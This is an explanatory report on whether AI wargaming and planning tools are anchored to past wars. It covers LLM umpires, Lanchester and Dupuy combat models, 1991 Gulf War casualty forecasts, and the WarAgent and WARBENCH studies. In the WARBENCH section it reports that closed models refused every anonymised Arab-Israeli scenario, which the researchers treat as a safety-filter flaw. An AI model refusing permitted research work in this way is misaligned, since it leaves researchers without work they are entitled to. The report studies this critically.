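# Whether AI wargaming and planning tools encode the last war

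## What the question means and which tools it concerns

AI wargaming and planning tools are programs that play in simulated conflicts, referee them, or help military staffs write and compare plans. Many of the newest use large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict the next word from large amounts of text and are then trained further to follow instructions. Others use different kinds of machine learning or hand-written rules. Nearly everything such a program could learn about war comes from wars that are over, which raises the worry that its advice will suit the last war better than the next. A separate worry is that its advice will lean toward force.

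The complaint about preparing for the last war is older than computers. O'Toole (2026), in *Proverb Origin*, traced it to November 1919, when the journalist Robert Blatchford wrote that the ordinary statesman or military man "always prepares for the last war". Over the next decade other writers said the same of visiting statesmen, battle fleets and military correspondents, before generals became the usual target. Some people think the jibe is unfair. The blog post *Fighting the Last War* (2025), from Naval Gazing, grants that recent combat shapes military thought, but adds that armies often react by swearing never to do anything like it again. That reaction can also mislead, because a program built on a generation of such thinking may rule out a move that new conditions have made sensible.

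### Two claims that can come apart

"Encoding the last war" is too vague to test, so it helps to split it into two problems. *Historical anchoring* is advice that follows a past pattern even when the present facts support different advice. *Escalation bias* is a tendency to choose more forceful actions than a stated comparison, such as human players or another model, in the same situation.

Suppose a rival state is putting missiles on an island near a naval power and, according to the briefing, the remaining parts are arriving by air. One tool recommends a naval quarantine and a quiet trade of concessions, roughly what the United States did over Cuba in 1962, even though ships would not stop the parts from arriving. This is historical anchoring, but the advice is mild, and human players might well have chosen something harsher. Another tool takes the aircraft into account and recommends bombing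 the island's airfield instead of a quarantine, while most experienced officers with the same briefing choose talks. This advice is not based on 1962, but it shows escalation bias relative to those officers.

The claims also need different evidence. Showing anchoring requires a defensible view of the right decision given the facts, while showing escalation bias requires a comparison group. That comparison does not establish who was right, because the officers may have been too timid.

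### The jobs a tool can do

NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* defines wargames as representations of conflict or competition in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences. If an automated system makes the decisions, the handbook classes the exercise as computer-assisted analysis. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda and the wargaming researcher Andrew Reddie (2026) also call it a category error to treat games between models as wargames, because those games produce data about models and not about people. Researchers still call both kinds of exercise wargames. Data about models is the right data for studying how models behave, but it is a poor guide to how a crisis between human leaders would go.

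An AI tool can fill several roles in a wargame. As a *player*, it chooses moves for a government or a commander. As an *umpire*, it adjudicates, meaning it decides what results from the players' moves. It can also write the scenario. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes Snow Globe, a program in which LLMs do all of this. The program keeps a running record of the game. Each player model gets that record and produces its character's response. A control model then describes what could plausibly follow, including events that no leader ordered, such as riots or terrorism. The control model can also write the opening situation and the "injects", which are plot developments introduced to advance the game.

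The umpire's job deserves more attention than it usually gets, because all the players have to accept the umpire's rulings. If a model's rulings rest on an outdated view of what tanks can do, the human players will learn that view. The models' rulings in *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) were also less stable when the models had more freedom. The study held the die rolls fixed and had Anthropic's Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rule on 378 scripted player actions from nine games. When the models could only adjust a difficulty number from a rulebook, running the same model again changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes. When they set the number themselves, a rerun changed 14 to 16 per cent. These figures measure stability, not correctness, and rulings can be stable even when the rulebook is thirty years out of date.

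Outside a wargame, a tool can draft or score plans. A course of action (COA) is one candidate plan that a staff develops and compares with others before the commander chooses. Staffs commonly test each COA by playing it against an imagined enemy, a practice that the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) treats as only one application of wargaming. A tool can also advise an officer by answering questions, without any game.

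Panda and Reddie would keep LLMs mostly in supporting jobs, such as helping game control judge quickly whether an unusual move is plausible. Anchoring could easily do harm in this role, because a model that judges plausibility from past wars could underrate the moves that would decide a new kind of war.

### Three kinds of program

In a rule-based combat simulation, people write the rules and fill in the tables. *IFPV* (2026), which presents a system for generating and checking operational plans, describes such simulations as interpretable and reproducible. An analyst who dislikes a result can look for the rule or number that produced it.

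A reinforcement-learning agent plays a simulated game many times, and training shifts it toward the choices that earned higher scores. It can do this without processing any text about real wars, and it learns whatever approach to combat the simulator rewards. If tanks in the simulator can cross open ground unseen, the agent will learn to send them across.

An LLM takes a situation and produces an answer, both in ordinary language. The answer reflects much that nobody specified, and no one can trace an error to a number in a table. Answers also vary between runs. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, repeated a conversation with Microsoft Copilot on another day and got different suggestions for no apparent reason. That version of Copilot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, but Epstein's reruns show that answers from the much newer Opus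 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still vary.

Developers also combine these programs. In the *IFPV* system, LLMs draft plans and a simulation plays them out and scores them, so the simulation's assumptions partly determine which drafts score well.

### How the past gets in

*Training text* is the broadest route. An LLM learns from published text, which covers old wars far more than weapons that arrived last year. There has never been a nuclear war between states, so text on the subject draws on theory and public threats instead of experience. Panda and Reddie offer this imbalance as one explanation for escalation in simulated crises. When a test case resembles a famous one, a model may also engage in *recitation*, reproducing remembered events instead of working from the facts given.

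*Doctrine in the prompt* is easier to see. A staff officer can paste in a manual, or the system can fetch one. When the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, launched its GenAI.mil platform, it advertised retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. In June 2026 the department moved GAMECHANGER, its tool for searching official policy, onto the same platform. Retrieval keeps answers close to current guidance, so the answers will tend to be outdated if the guidance is. This is simple to fix, because someone can replace the document.

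*Planning figures* from past battles, such as expected losses or rates of advance, can reach a tool through a spreadsheet, a table or a simulation. Some have a weaker link to history than their labels suggest. The Dupuy Institute's *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?* examines a table of "minimum historical planning ratios" in a 2014 Army field manual. The table grew out of the rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. The institute, which studies historical combat data, found no clear historical source for the table or the rule, and could not tell whether the ratios compare numbers of soldiers, firepower or something else. A spreadsheet that the Army's staff college developed in 2012 also estimated losses from force ratios, although the institute says the historical data show no correlation between the two. The Army may have changed its methods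 since. The case complicates the charge that these tools encode the last war, because a program that uses such a table would be encoding a staff tradition that may not describe any war.

*The simulator's rules* set what a reinforcement-learning agent can learn and how an LLM's plan will score. What the simulator rewards matters as much as its physics. *WARBENCH* (2026), a set of tests for LLMs in military decision-making, cautions that rewarding enemy casualties or captured territory risks repeating old fallacies about attrition. Designers can keep rules current if they have fresh measurements. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the US Naval War College corrected its game rules between the world wars using results from live fleet exercises, including the measured accuracy of air attacks. Admiral Nimitz told the college in 1950 that nothing in the war with Japan had come as a surprise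 except the kamikaze attacks. He was speaking to a friendly audience and probably overstated it, but measurement could not have added a tactic to the rules that nobody had imagined.

*Human feedback* comes late in an LLM's training, when people compare answers and developers train the model toward the ones those people prefer. Raters who find familiar plans more convincing than strange ones would push the model toward familiar plans. This is the most speculative of the routes to anchoring. Panda and Reddie discuss it only in connection with escalation, and they find that link reasonable.

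Several of these routes can affect the advice at once, and the finished advice does not show which one mattered. A tester can sometimes find out by removing one, for instance by taking the manual out of the prompt and running the case again.

### When using history is a fault

History is still most of the evidence anyone has about war, so it isn't something to filter out. American Heritage's *Fighting The Last War, and the Next One*, an essay from October 2001, points out that preparing for the last war is sound when military technology is stable, as it was during the long age of black powder and sail. Marlborough and Wellington won by fighting the last war very well. According to the essay, the habit became a famous blunder only in the past century and a half, when weapons and tactics began to change quickly.

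Statisticians call this difficulty *nonstationarity*, meaning that the process generating the data changes over time, so old cases no longer represent new ones. Soldiers have a looser version of the idea. A Belfer Center article on how the US military uses history cites Clausewitz's distinction between war's enduring nature and its changing character. That distinction is useful but coarse, because different facts about war age at different speeds. The marching pace of a loaded infantryman has barely changed in a century, but the chance that a column of vehicles crosses ten kilometres unobserved is very different now that cheap drones are widespread. A tool that relied on old figures for both would still get the marching pace right but would misjudge the column's chance of going unseen. Using history is therefore a fault only when the conditions behind a pattern have gone and the advice still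 follows it.

This suggests a test in which a fact that should change the advice is altered, everything else stays the same, and researchers check whether the advice changes. Versions of this test recur throughout the research. In the island case, the missile parts arrive by sea in one version of the briefing and by air in the other. A tool that recommends the same quarantine in both versions fails the test.

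Before running this test, the tester has to write down which way the advice should move, or any movement will look like success. The tester has to rerun the unchanged case as well. With no fact altered, Epstein's free-ruling umpires changed about 15 outcomes in every 100, so if a new fact changed 17, that would be almost no evidence that the fact had an effect. The tester must also compare results case by case, because totals can hide changes. In the same experiment, a panel of four model judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successful actions changed by only 8 because most of the reversals cancelled out.

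Even a clear failure can have causes other than historical anchoring. The model may have missed the crucial sentence in a long briefing, which is a different defect. Or the quarantine may still make sense as a signal of resolve, in which case the tester picked the wrong fact. The test also doesn't measure escalation bias unless a person or another model gets the same briefings.

### Who has these tools

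The U.S. military already has wide access to generative AI. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in an email that Joint Base San Antonio published that it was on the desktops of all military personnel, civilians and contractors. The War Department added versions of Grok and ChatGPT at the end of August 2026. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the department lists planning among the unclassified work that its version of ChatGPT supports.

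The reported usage figures are large but seem inconsistent. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official who put the total at 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel, with about half a million using it nearly every day. The official also said that frontier models would be added to the secret and top-secret networks. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported that higher figure, also citing a top official. One week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the system, so the officials were presumably counting different things or using figures from different dates. Neither figure shows how many people use the platform for military planning rather than office paperwork.

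Purpose-built planning tools have reached far fewer people. In March 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose Scale AI to build Thunderforge, a prototype for the US commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe (DefenseScoop, 2025). The contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, describes AI agents that simulate wargames and refine proposed courses of action. By June, the Indo-Pacific command was preparing to use Thunderforge in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025).

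Allied forces have also had some exposure. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Joint Warfighter Experiment 2025* (2025) describes a week in November 2025 when American and allied participants tried AI and simulation tools in a shared digital wargaming environment. NATO's science organisation had a research group studying military applications of LLMs, which Johansson and Riihonen listed as ongoing in 2025.

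## How combat models built on past wars forecast later ones

Armies were calculating the results of battles long before AI chatbots could produce plans. Several of those forecasts were recorded before a war began, so analysts could check them afterwards. The older models are also simple enough for analysts to work out why they fail.

### Lanchester's square law

In 1914 the British engineer F. W. Lanchester proposed equations for how two forces wear each other down. If A and B are the numbers of soldiers on the two sides, his square law is:

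dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Each side loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. The coefficient a is the number of B's soldiers that one A soldier puts out of action per day, and b is the number of A's soldiers that one B soldier puts out of action per day. The law suits aimed fire, where many shooters can pick the same target.

Suppose A has 1,000 soldiers, B has 800, and their soldiers are equally effective, with a = b = 0.05. On the first day A loses about 40 soldiers and B loses about 50. The gap then widens, because B has fewer shooters each day. The quantity aA² − bB² stays constant, which gives the square law its name, so when B has nobody left, A has √(1,000² − 800²) = 600. The fight takes about 22 days. If B's commander instead sends in two groups of 400, one after the other, A finishes with about 825. Lanchester used this kind of calculation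 to show the value of concentrating forces.

Suppose A's planners took b from an earlier battle, but its real value in this one is 0.08. B wins with about 120 soldiers left. The planners counted both armies correctly but predicted the wrong winner because their value for b was wrong for this battle.

An analyst estimates a coefficient by dividing one side's losses by the number of soldier-days the enemy spent fighting it. *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law* (Stymfal, 2022) retraces how J. H. Engel did this in 1954 for Iwo Jima, the Pacific island that US forces took in early 1945. Engel assumed that all 21,500 Japanese defenders were lost. He divided that number by the sum of American strength on each of 36 days and got 0.0106 Japanese losses per American per day. He used this rate to estimate how many defenders remained each day, then divided American losses by the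 sum of those daily estimates and got 0.0544 American losses per defender per day. By these figures, one Japanese soldier caused about five times as many casualties a day as one American. The defenders were firing from caves and bunkers, so the ratio reflects conditions on the island at least as much as the soldiers' abilities.

### What the daily records showed

On paper, the Iwo Jima fit is very close. Engel judged it by eye, and Stymfal calculated an R² of 0.99, which means the model accounts for roughly 99% of the variation in the data.

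There are good reasons to discount that number. It measures the fit to American troop strength, not to daily losses, and the biggest jumps in strength came from reinforcements, which the analyst adds to the model by hand. Nobody has daily Japanese figures, so the model's Japanese curve only had to start and end at the right values. The linear law, in which losses depend on the product of both sides' sizes, also fit well, scoring 0.90, and the logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend only on its own size, scored 0.94. Because three different theories all fit, the fit doesn't help much in choosing between them. The battle was also unusual because it was a continuous fight to the death in which the two sides never swapped attack and defence.

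The Ardennes in 1944–45 and Kursk in 1943 are harder tests, because historians have compiled daily records for both sides. Jerome Bracken fitted attrition models to ten days of the Ardennes campaign and found that the linear law did best. Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) used data from the whole campaign, added air sorties, and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted.

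At Kursk the answer depended on which soldiers the analyst counted. Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, applied Bracken's method to every combat unit in the campaign and accounted for only 9 per cent of the variation in daily losses. When he kept only the units that were actually fighting, the figure rose to 38 per cent. He then tuned the relative weights of soldiers, tanks, armoured carriers and guns. This brought the linear law to 0.62 and the logarithmic law to 0.54, while the square law, supposedly the one for modern combat, managed 0.29. (These are fits to daily losses, so they are not comparable with the 0.99 from Iwo Jima.)

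Dinges also noticed that, although the Soviets had the larger force overall, the Germans on average had more soldiers in the fighting. On 5 July, about 248,000 Germans were in action against about 85,000 Soviets. Historians had tended to credit German training and equipment for how close the offensive came to success. A model fitted to the total forces would likewise overstate German quality, because the German advantage came partly from having more soldiers in contact.

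Dinges reports that an earlier thesis by Turker Turkes found that the parameters fitted to the Ardennes did not fit Kursk. Those battles were less than two years apart in the same war, and the German army fought in both. If the parameters don't fit both battles, it is hard to see why they would fit a war several decades later. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) found that many versions of the equations fitted about equally well, that none of the basic laws fitted particularly well, and that no version with constant coefficients fitted very well.

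Designers built Lanchester's equations into ground combat models in the late 1960s and early 1970s without rigorous testing, according to The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016). The post lists nine later tests on ground combat and concludes that none of them established the square law or, really, the linear one. The institute has a stake in this, since it helped build the Ardennes and Kursk databases and its founder developed a rival model. Its verdict is also a bit harsh, because one of the listed tests, Dinges's thesis, found a respectable linear fit. Still, nobody has found coefficients that a planner could safely apply from one land battle to the next.

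*Lanchester combat models* offers an explanation more favorable to the square law. The law describes constant slaughter without tactics, but such battles are seldom well recorded, and the well-recorded ones tend to be series of small engagements. This explanation may well be right, but it doesn't help a planner whose next battle is also a series of small engagements.

### Dupuy's model and its human factor

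Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel, thought that the missing ingredient was history. His research organisation compiled records of engagements from the Second World War and the Arab-Israeli wars, and he used them to build the Quantified Judgment Model. In outline, a side's combat power P is:

P = S × V × CEV

S is the strength of the force, which the analyst calculates by adding up the lethality scores of its weapons. These scores reflect factors such as range and rate of fire. V adjusts for circumstances, including terrain, weather, surprise and whether the side is attacking or defending. CEV, the combat effectiveness value, covers leadership, training, morale and anything else that makes one army better than another with the same equipment. The side with the greater P should win.

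Morale cannot be measured directly, so Dupuy inferred its effect from battle results. If weapons and terrain made two sides equal, but the result looked as though one had twice the power, he gave that side a combat effectiveness value (CEV) of 2. This was a sensible way to account for human factors when most modellers left them out, but a CEV also contains everything else the model missed, including errors such as miscounting which forces were in contact at Kursk.

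In *The Base of Sand Problem*, a 1991 RAND Corporation paper, Davis and Blumenthal called Dupuy the leader in using historical information for combat modelling. They noted that raw force ratios had no relationship to who won past battles, and that the data begin to make sense once a model adjusts for terrain, preparation and fighting quality. But some of the key values may be unknown in advance, so the models are sometimes better at describing a battle afterwards than at predicting it.

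### Forecasts of the 1991 Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and over the next five months analysts published estimates of the casualties that would result from driving the Iraqi army out. Dupuy made his with a successor to his first model and presented it to Congress in December. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) compares the main estimates. The table also includes the figure for Dupuy's preferred plan, taken from his post-mortem in *Accuracy of Pre-Kuwait War Forecasts* (Dupuy 1991).

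| Forecaster | Basis | US casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs and National Security Council, per press reports, September 1990 | Reportedly Defense Department computer models | 20,000–30,000 dead and wounded |
| Barry Posen, November 1990 | Loss rates from Normandy in 1944 and Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973 | 4,000–10,000 |
| Joshua Epstein, December 1990 | His own combat model | 3,000–16,000 |
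| Trevor Dupuy, before the war | Model built on historical battles | 5,759 |
| John Mearsheimer, January 1991 | Qualitative comparison of the armies | Fewer than 1,000 killed |
| US Army planners, February 1991 | Army planning methods | 20,000 in the first five days |
| **Outcome** | | **148 killed and 467 wounded in action** |

Dupuy's forecast was much closer than the Pentagon's but still about nine times too high. In *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, an Army monograph, Anderson (2020) gives Dupuy's forecast as a lower 3,337 and uses the comparison to argue for methods based on historical data. Even that figure is more than five times the outcome. Dupuy allowed a margin of 50 per cent either way, but figures in The Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* (2016) show that the true number fell below every range that included a ground attack.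 He predicted the war's length more accurately, expecting 30 to 42 days for a war that lasted 43.

Mearsheimer, a political scientist who used no casualty model, made the closest forecast of deaths. One war isn't enough to show that judgment beats calculation, and with this many forecasters, someone was likely to come close. He also expected successful breakthrough battles and, like everyone else, failed to predict the long air campaign.

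Even a more favorable precedent would have led the other forecasters to overestimate the coalition's losses. Some people had suggested Israel's lopsided victory in 1967 as a guide, but the coalition's loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's. The Los Angeles Times' *Doomsday for War Forecasts* (1991), published as the fighting ended, quoted Stephen Hess of the Brookings Institution as telling reporters that "we were all fighting the last war", by which he meant Vietnam or the Iran-Iraq War.

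### Wrong numbers and wrong assumptions

Some of the error came from bad inputs. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016) compares Dupuy's inputs with later official estimates. He had assumed 480,000 Iraqi troops against 435,000 on the coalition side. In fact, about 336,000 Iraqis were in and near Kuwait when the war began, and desertion and bombing had cut them to between 200,000 and 220,000 by the time the ground attack started. The coalition had about 540,000. The model therefore started the ground war with the Iraqis slightly ahead in numbers, when the coalition should have been ahead by roughly two and a half to one. The right figures would have corrected this without any change to the equations.

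Other errors came from the scenario the forecasters gave their models. They expected a hard ground battle between two armies that would both fight, but the war consisted of 38 days of bombing followed by about 100 hours of ground combat against troops who mostly wanted to surrender. Joshua Epstein's defence to the Los Angeles Times was that "if the war doesn't happen, the model doesn't apply". That is a fair point, but a planner needs to know beforehand whether the model applies, and can't determine that from its equations.

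Modelers can easily hide a wrong assumption by adjusting a number. After the war, Dupuy raised his estimate of the coalition's relative effectiveness, allowed for surprise and the air campaign, and recalculated US casualties in the ground war as 496. The report gives the actual figure as 423, but the 95 killed and 368 wounded it lists add up to 463. The new estimate is close to either figure, but Dupuy already knew the outcome when he made it. A low enough score for Iraqi effectiveness will reproduce the results of a mass surrender, but the same score will mislead anyone who applies it to an Iraqi unit that decides to fight.

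Official forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine erred in the opposite direction. In early February 2022 General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full-scale attack, with about 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian military deaths. Kyiv held, and by early April the Russian forces around it had withdrawn. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators in March that he had doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this had been a bad assessment. No combat model is publicly known to have produced the 72-hour figure, so the episode is weaker evidence about models than the Gulf War is.

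The forecasts for 1991 and 2022 are good evidence that will to fight is hard to predict. Forecasters overrated it in the Iraqis in 1991 and underrated it in the Ukrainians in 2022. Someone who had learned from 1991 to discount a defender's resolve would have done worse in 2022, and the Afghan army's sudden collapse in August 2021 would have encouraged the same mistake. Nobody can observe will to fight until the shooting starts, and fitting a model to old battles can't establish what it will be in the next war.

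### The "base of sand" critique and the reply

Davis and Blumenthal wrote most of their paper before the Gulf War and updated it in February 1991, before the ground attack. Both had spent their careers building military models, and they called the Defense Department's approach to modelling fatally flawed. The department was spending heavily on faster computers and networked games but very little on finding out whether the models resembled combat. Organisations sometimes accepted a new model because it produced the same answers as the old one in less time.

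Their examples show how officers can absorb a doctrine from a model without anyone intending it. In many large wargames, officers "learned" that an offensive fails without a big numerical advantage, because the models understated the effects of surprise, rapid manoeuvre and flank attacks. Modellers capped the speed of Soviet attacks at rates that Western officers found believable, although Soviet doctrine called for faster ones. When NATO asked in 1989 how few divisions could hold its front, estimates ran from 15 to 45, and the people presenting them did not at first mention the disagreement.

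In November 1990, when the United States was considering an offensive in Kuwait, most of the available models dealt almost exclusively with American and allied forces on the defensive. Modellers had built them around holding the border between the two Germanies against a Soviet attack, which never came. The models encoded the war that NATO had expected for decades. Models of an expected war can be just as out of date as models of the last one, and they have even less evidence behind them.

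Defenders of combat models usually reply that analysts run them to compare options, not to predict a war. A model that exaggerates losses for every plan may still rank the plans correctly. The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) revived the "base of sand" charge, and in December 2018 three Army modellers published an article that the institute described as partly a rebuttal.

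Dupuy's own forecasts lend the reply some support. He estimated 10,190 to 11,290 US casualties for a frontal assault, 7,763 to 8,863 for a double envelopment, and 2,422 to 6,809 for a longer campaign of air attack and raids before the ground offensive. These estimates were all far too high, but he advised bombing first and avoiding a frontal attack as the main effort, and the plan that worked was similar. Nobody tried the frontal assault, so his ranking of the options remains untested.

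But comparing options with a model only works if its errors affect every option about equally, and often they don't. Davis and Blumenthal point out that models which add up weapon scores always rate light infantry poorly, while more detailed analysis that allows for terrain can make it look highly cost-effective for certain missions. An analyst using such a model to compare two force structures would rank them in the wrong order. They wanted people to use models to explore uncertainty and not as "answer machines". That is a better defence of models than the usual one about comparison, but it requires running the model across many assumptions, including unwelcome ones such as an enemy who won't fight.

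### What carries over to learned systems

A planning tool that takes its loss rates from a manual directly faces the problem of whether rates drawn from past wars hold in later ones, however fluent its prose. The same problem applies to an LLM whose plans are scored by a Lanchester-style simulator.

The general form of Lanchester's equations has four adjustable numbers, and in the Kursk work, several quite different settings described the battle about equally well. A neural network has vastly more adjustable numbers, so its ability to reproduce past battles is even weaker evidence that it will predict the next one correctly. Wars are also rare, and each new one provides only a single result to check a forecast against.

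An LLM would not necessarily repeat the errors of 1991. It can revise its estimate after reading a rumour that enemy conscripts are deserting, which Lanchester's equations have no term for. Mearsheimer's forecast was a reasoned comparison in words, closer to what an LLM produces than to Dupuy's calculations. However, most commentary published in late 1990 predicted fierce resistance from battle-hardened Iraqi troops, and training on it would have pushed an LLM toward the same prediction.

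Critics could compare Dupuy's troop counts with the real ones, but nobody could do that with whatever an LLM had learned from its training data about Iraqi soldiers.

None of this history bears on escalation bias, because Lanchester's equations and Dupuy's model both assume that two sides are already fighting, and neither represents the decision to fight.

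## Tests that replay past wars or change their facts

Dupuy published his Gulf War forecast before the fighting began, so he could not have known the result. An LLM that replays the summer of 1914 was trained on accounts of what happened, probably thousands of them. If it produces the right alliances and declarations of war, it may have inferred them from the situation or reproduced them from its training data, and the output looks the same either way.

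Researchers call a test *contaminated* when the model's training data contain its answers. Contamination also spoils forecasting tests, but it is a particular problem for replays of past wars, because a model that has memorized the events of 1914 perfectly gets full marks and is also the most likely to go wrong when the facts change. Tests that change the facts are therefore much more informative than replays. Researchers have done a little of this testing with wars and much more with arithmetic, chess and physics, where they can check the new correct answer.

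### Replaying 1914

Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, had LLMs play the states involved in the two world wars and in China's Warring States period. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, all long superseded. Each state had a profile covering its leadership, forces, resources, old quarrels, main policy and public mood. The researchers announced a trigger, such as the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914, and the states responded over several rounds by mobilising, making treaties or declaring war.

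After six rounds, the researchers compared the game with lists of real events from Wikipedia. For wars they used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items on both lists by the number on at least one. Their list for 1914 has five declarations of war. A run that produced four of them and added two that never happened would score 4/7, or 57 per cent. Over seven runs GPT-4 averaged 55 per cent on this measure, Claude 2 averaged 17 and GPT-3.5 averaged 8. GPT-4 scored 78 on alliances, which needed a different measure.

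GPT-4's apparent best result, 92 per cent for mobilisation, means very little. The researchers list seven of the game's eight states as having mobilised, so a program that mobilised every state would score 88 per cent. Claude 2 scored 98 per cent on mobilisation even though it declared wars that the researchers called random. The list of wars also omits Britain's declaration of war on Germany on 4 August 1914, which fell on the last day the list covers. In the only GPT-4 run where the two countries went to war, the scoring therefore counted that war as an error.

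The researchers knew that the models might have memorized the war, so they disguised the countries, though not very well. Britain became Country B, France became Country F, and the murdered archduke became the king of Country A, but the United States kept its own name. The researchers also trained GPT-3.5 further on 108 examples describing a world in which Austria-Hungary never declared war in 1914. World war still broke out in the simulation, and they took this as a sign that it may not rely on memorized history. This is weak evidence, because GPT-3.5's wars had barely resembled the real ones before the extra training, so there was little sign that it had been using memorized history in the first place.

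In a more useful check, the researchers restored the real names and told the models to follow the historical record. By the second round, all three models scored 97 per cent on alliances, and their runs looked much alike. The disguised games had been less stable and had produced treaties that nobody signed in 1914. Fast agreement between different models is therefore a warning sign of recitation. The researchers changed the names and the instructions together, however, so the check does not show that real names alone cause recitation. Even when told to follow the record, the models scored below 20 per cent on declarations of war, because they listed wars from the whole conflict instead of its opening weeks.

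### Changing the trigger and the armies

Hua and colleagues then changed what started the crisis, giving GPT-4 three runs with each new trigger. When the trigger was just a sunny day on which nothing happened, the states formed the familiar two blocs and mobilised, but nobody declared war in any run. An invented naval clash between Britain and Germany led to war in one run, and an invented battle between Austria-Hungary and Russia over the Dardanelles led to a general war in two. GPT-4 was therefore evidently not replaying a world war in response to every prompt. The researchers nevertheless concluded that a major war was bound to come eventually, which the three peaceful runs do not support.

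Changing the size of the armies had less effect. The researchers cut Germany's army from 890,000 soldiers to 300,000 and tripled France's to 2.7 million. Germany still entered the war in about the fourth round, and France was no more willing to declare war. Changes of the same size to population and economic output made no obvious difference either. But when the researchers deleted the old quarrel between France and Germany from the profiles, the two countries stopped fighting each other. When they changed the description of the American public from isolationist to confident and patriotic, the United States sought alliances with Britain and France in the first round of every run.

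A government that has lost two-thirds of its army should at least hesitate, so the unchanged timing counts against GPT-4. But GPT-4 was not clearly reciting the history of 1914, because then it would have kept France and Germany at war even without the quarrel. It may have followed the sentences about motives and given little weight to the numbers. In a planning tool, that would be about as bad as reciting history, since force strengths change much faster than grievances from one war to the next.

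Some altered facts make better tests than others. *From Script to Stage* (2025) describes a replay of the Cuban Missile Crisis in which the researchers made President Kennedy a consistent hardliner, and the outcome shifted to a limited conflict. The simulation responded to the change, but an instruction to be a hardliner nearly dictates the answer. A harder test would change how the missile parts reach Cuba and leave the model to work out what follows. The researchers also measured how closely the simulation matched history by comparing texts for similar meaning. This measure is risky because "impose a quarantine" and "do not impose a quarantine" are very similar texts.

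In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, Kenneth Payne argues that the models' play was not anchored to the Cold War. He loosely based his two fictional powers on the United States and the Soviet Union of about 1958 to 1962. If those cues had steered the models, he argues, play would have converged on the careful crisis management of the Cold War. Instead, some games reached strategic nuclear war within four or five turns. This is good evidence that the models were not reproducing how the Cold War turned out, but they could still have been drawing on Cold War strategic theory, since strategists wrote at length about nuclear wars that never happened. Running the same game with profiles without Cold War cues would help to settle this.

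### WARBENCH and its 136 conflicts

*WARBENCH*, published in March 2026, covers far more wars. It turns 136 conflicts since 1945 into anonymised problems for a tactical commander, reducing large wars to a single engagement, such as the Handan campaign of 1945 in the Chinese Civil War. Only 19 of the cases are wars between states, while 55 are civil wars, 50 are insurgencies or similar asymmetric conflicts, and 12 fall into the "grey zone" short of open war. Three LLMs scored each plan out of ten for its choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of its own troops, and the plan did not have to match what the real commander did.

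To screen out memorised cases, the researchers gave each model the beginning of a scenario and checked whether its continuation closely matched the historical record. They then applied a statistical test for memorised text, which needs the probabilities a model assigns to each word. The makers of closed models do not release enough of these probabilities, so GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had only the first check. The researchers discarded any case that failed.

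This screening can catch remembered wording, but a model can also identify an event from its details. The published example, which mirrors the 2008 battle for Chad's capital, mentions a dust storm in early February, a rebel column that has crossed 600 kilometres of desert, a besieged presidential palace, T-55 tanks and Mi-24 helicopters. Anyone who knows the battle could probably identify it from these details.

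The refusals also suggest that the models recognised the Arab-Israeli cases. All three closed models refused the scenarios linked to that conflict, although the researchers had removed the country names. No model refused any case from the former Soviet region, where the violence was comparable. The researchers discuss this as a flaw in the models' safety filters.

The scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell as the wars became less conventional and the sides less equal.

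| Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between states (19) | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Civil war (55) | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Insurgency (50) | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Grey zone (12) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Force ratio up to 2:1 (32) | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Force ratio above 3:1 (71) | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

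The researchers suggest that models do best on wars between states because training text contains many well-documented battles from such wars and a lot of formal doctrine, but the experiment did not test this explanation. Wars between states may simply be easier problems, since the enemy wears uniforms and fewer civilians are in the way. The scoring rubric may also suit conventional battles. Three of the tested models served as judges, and the published check of the judges against human experts covered legal violations, not tactical quality.

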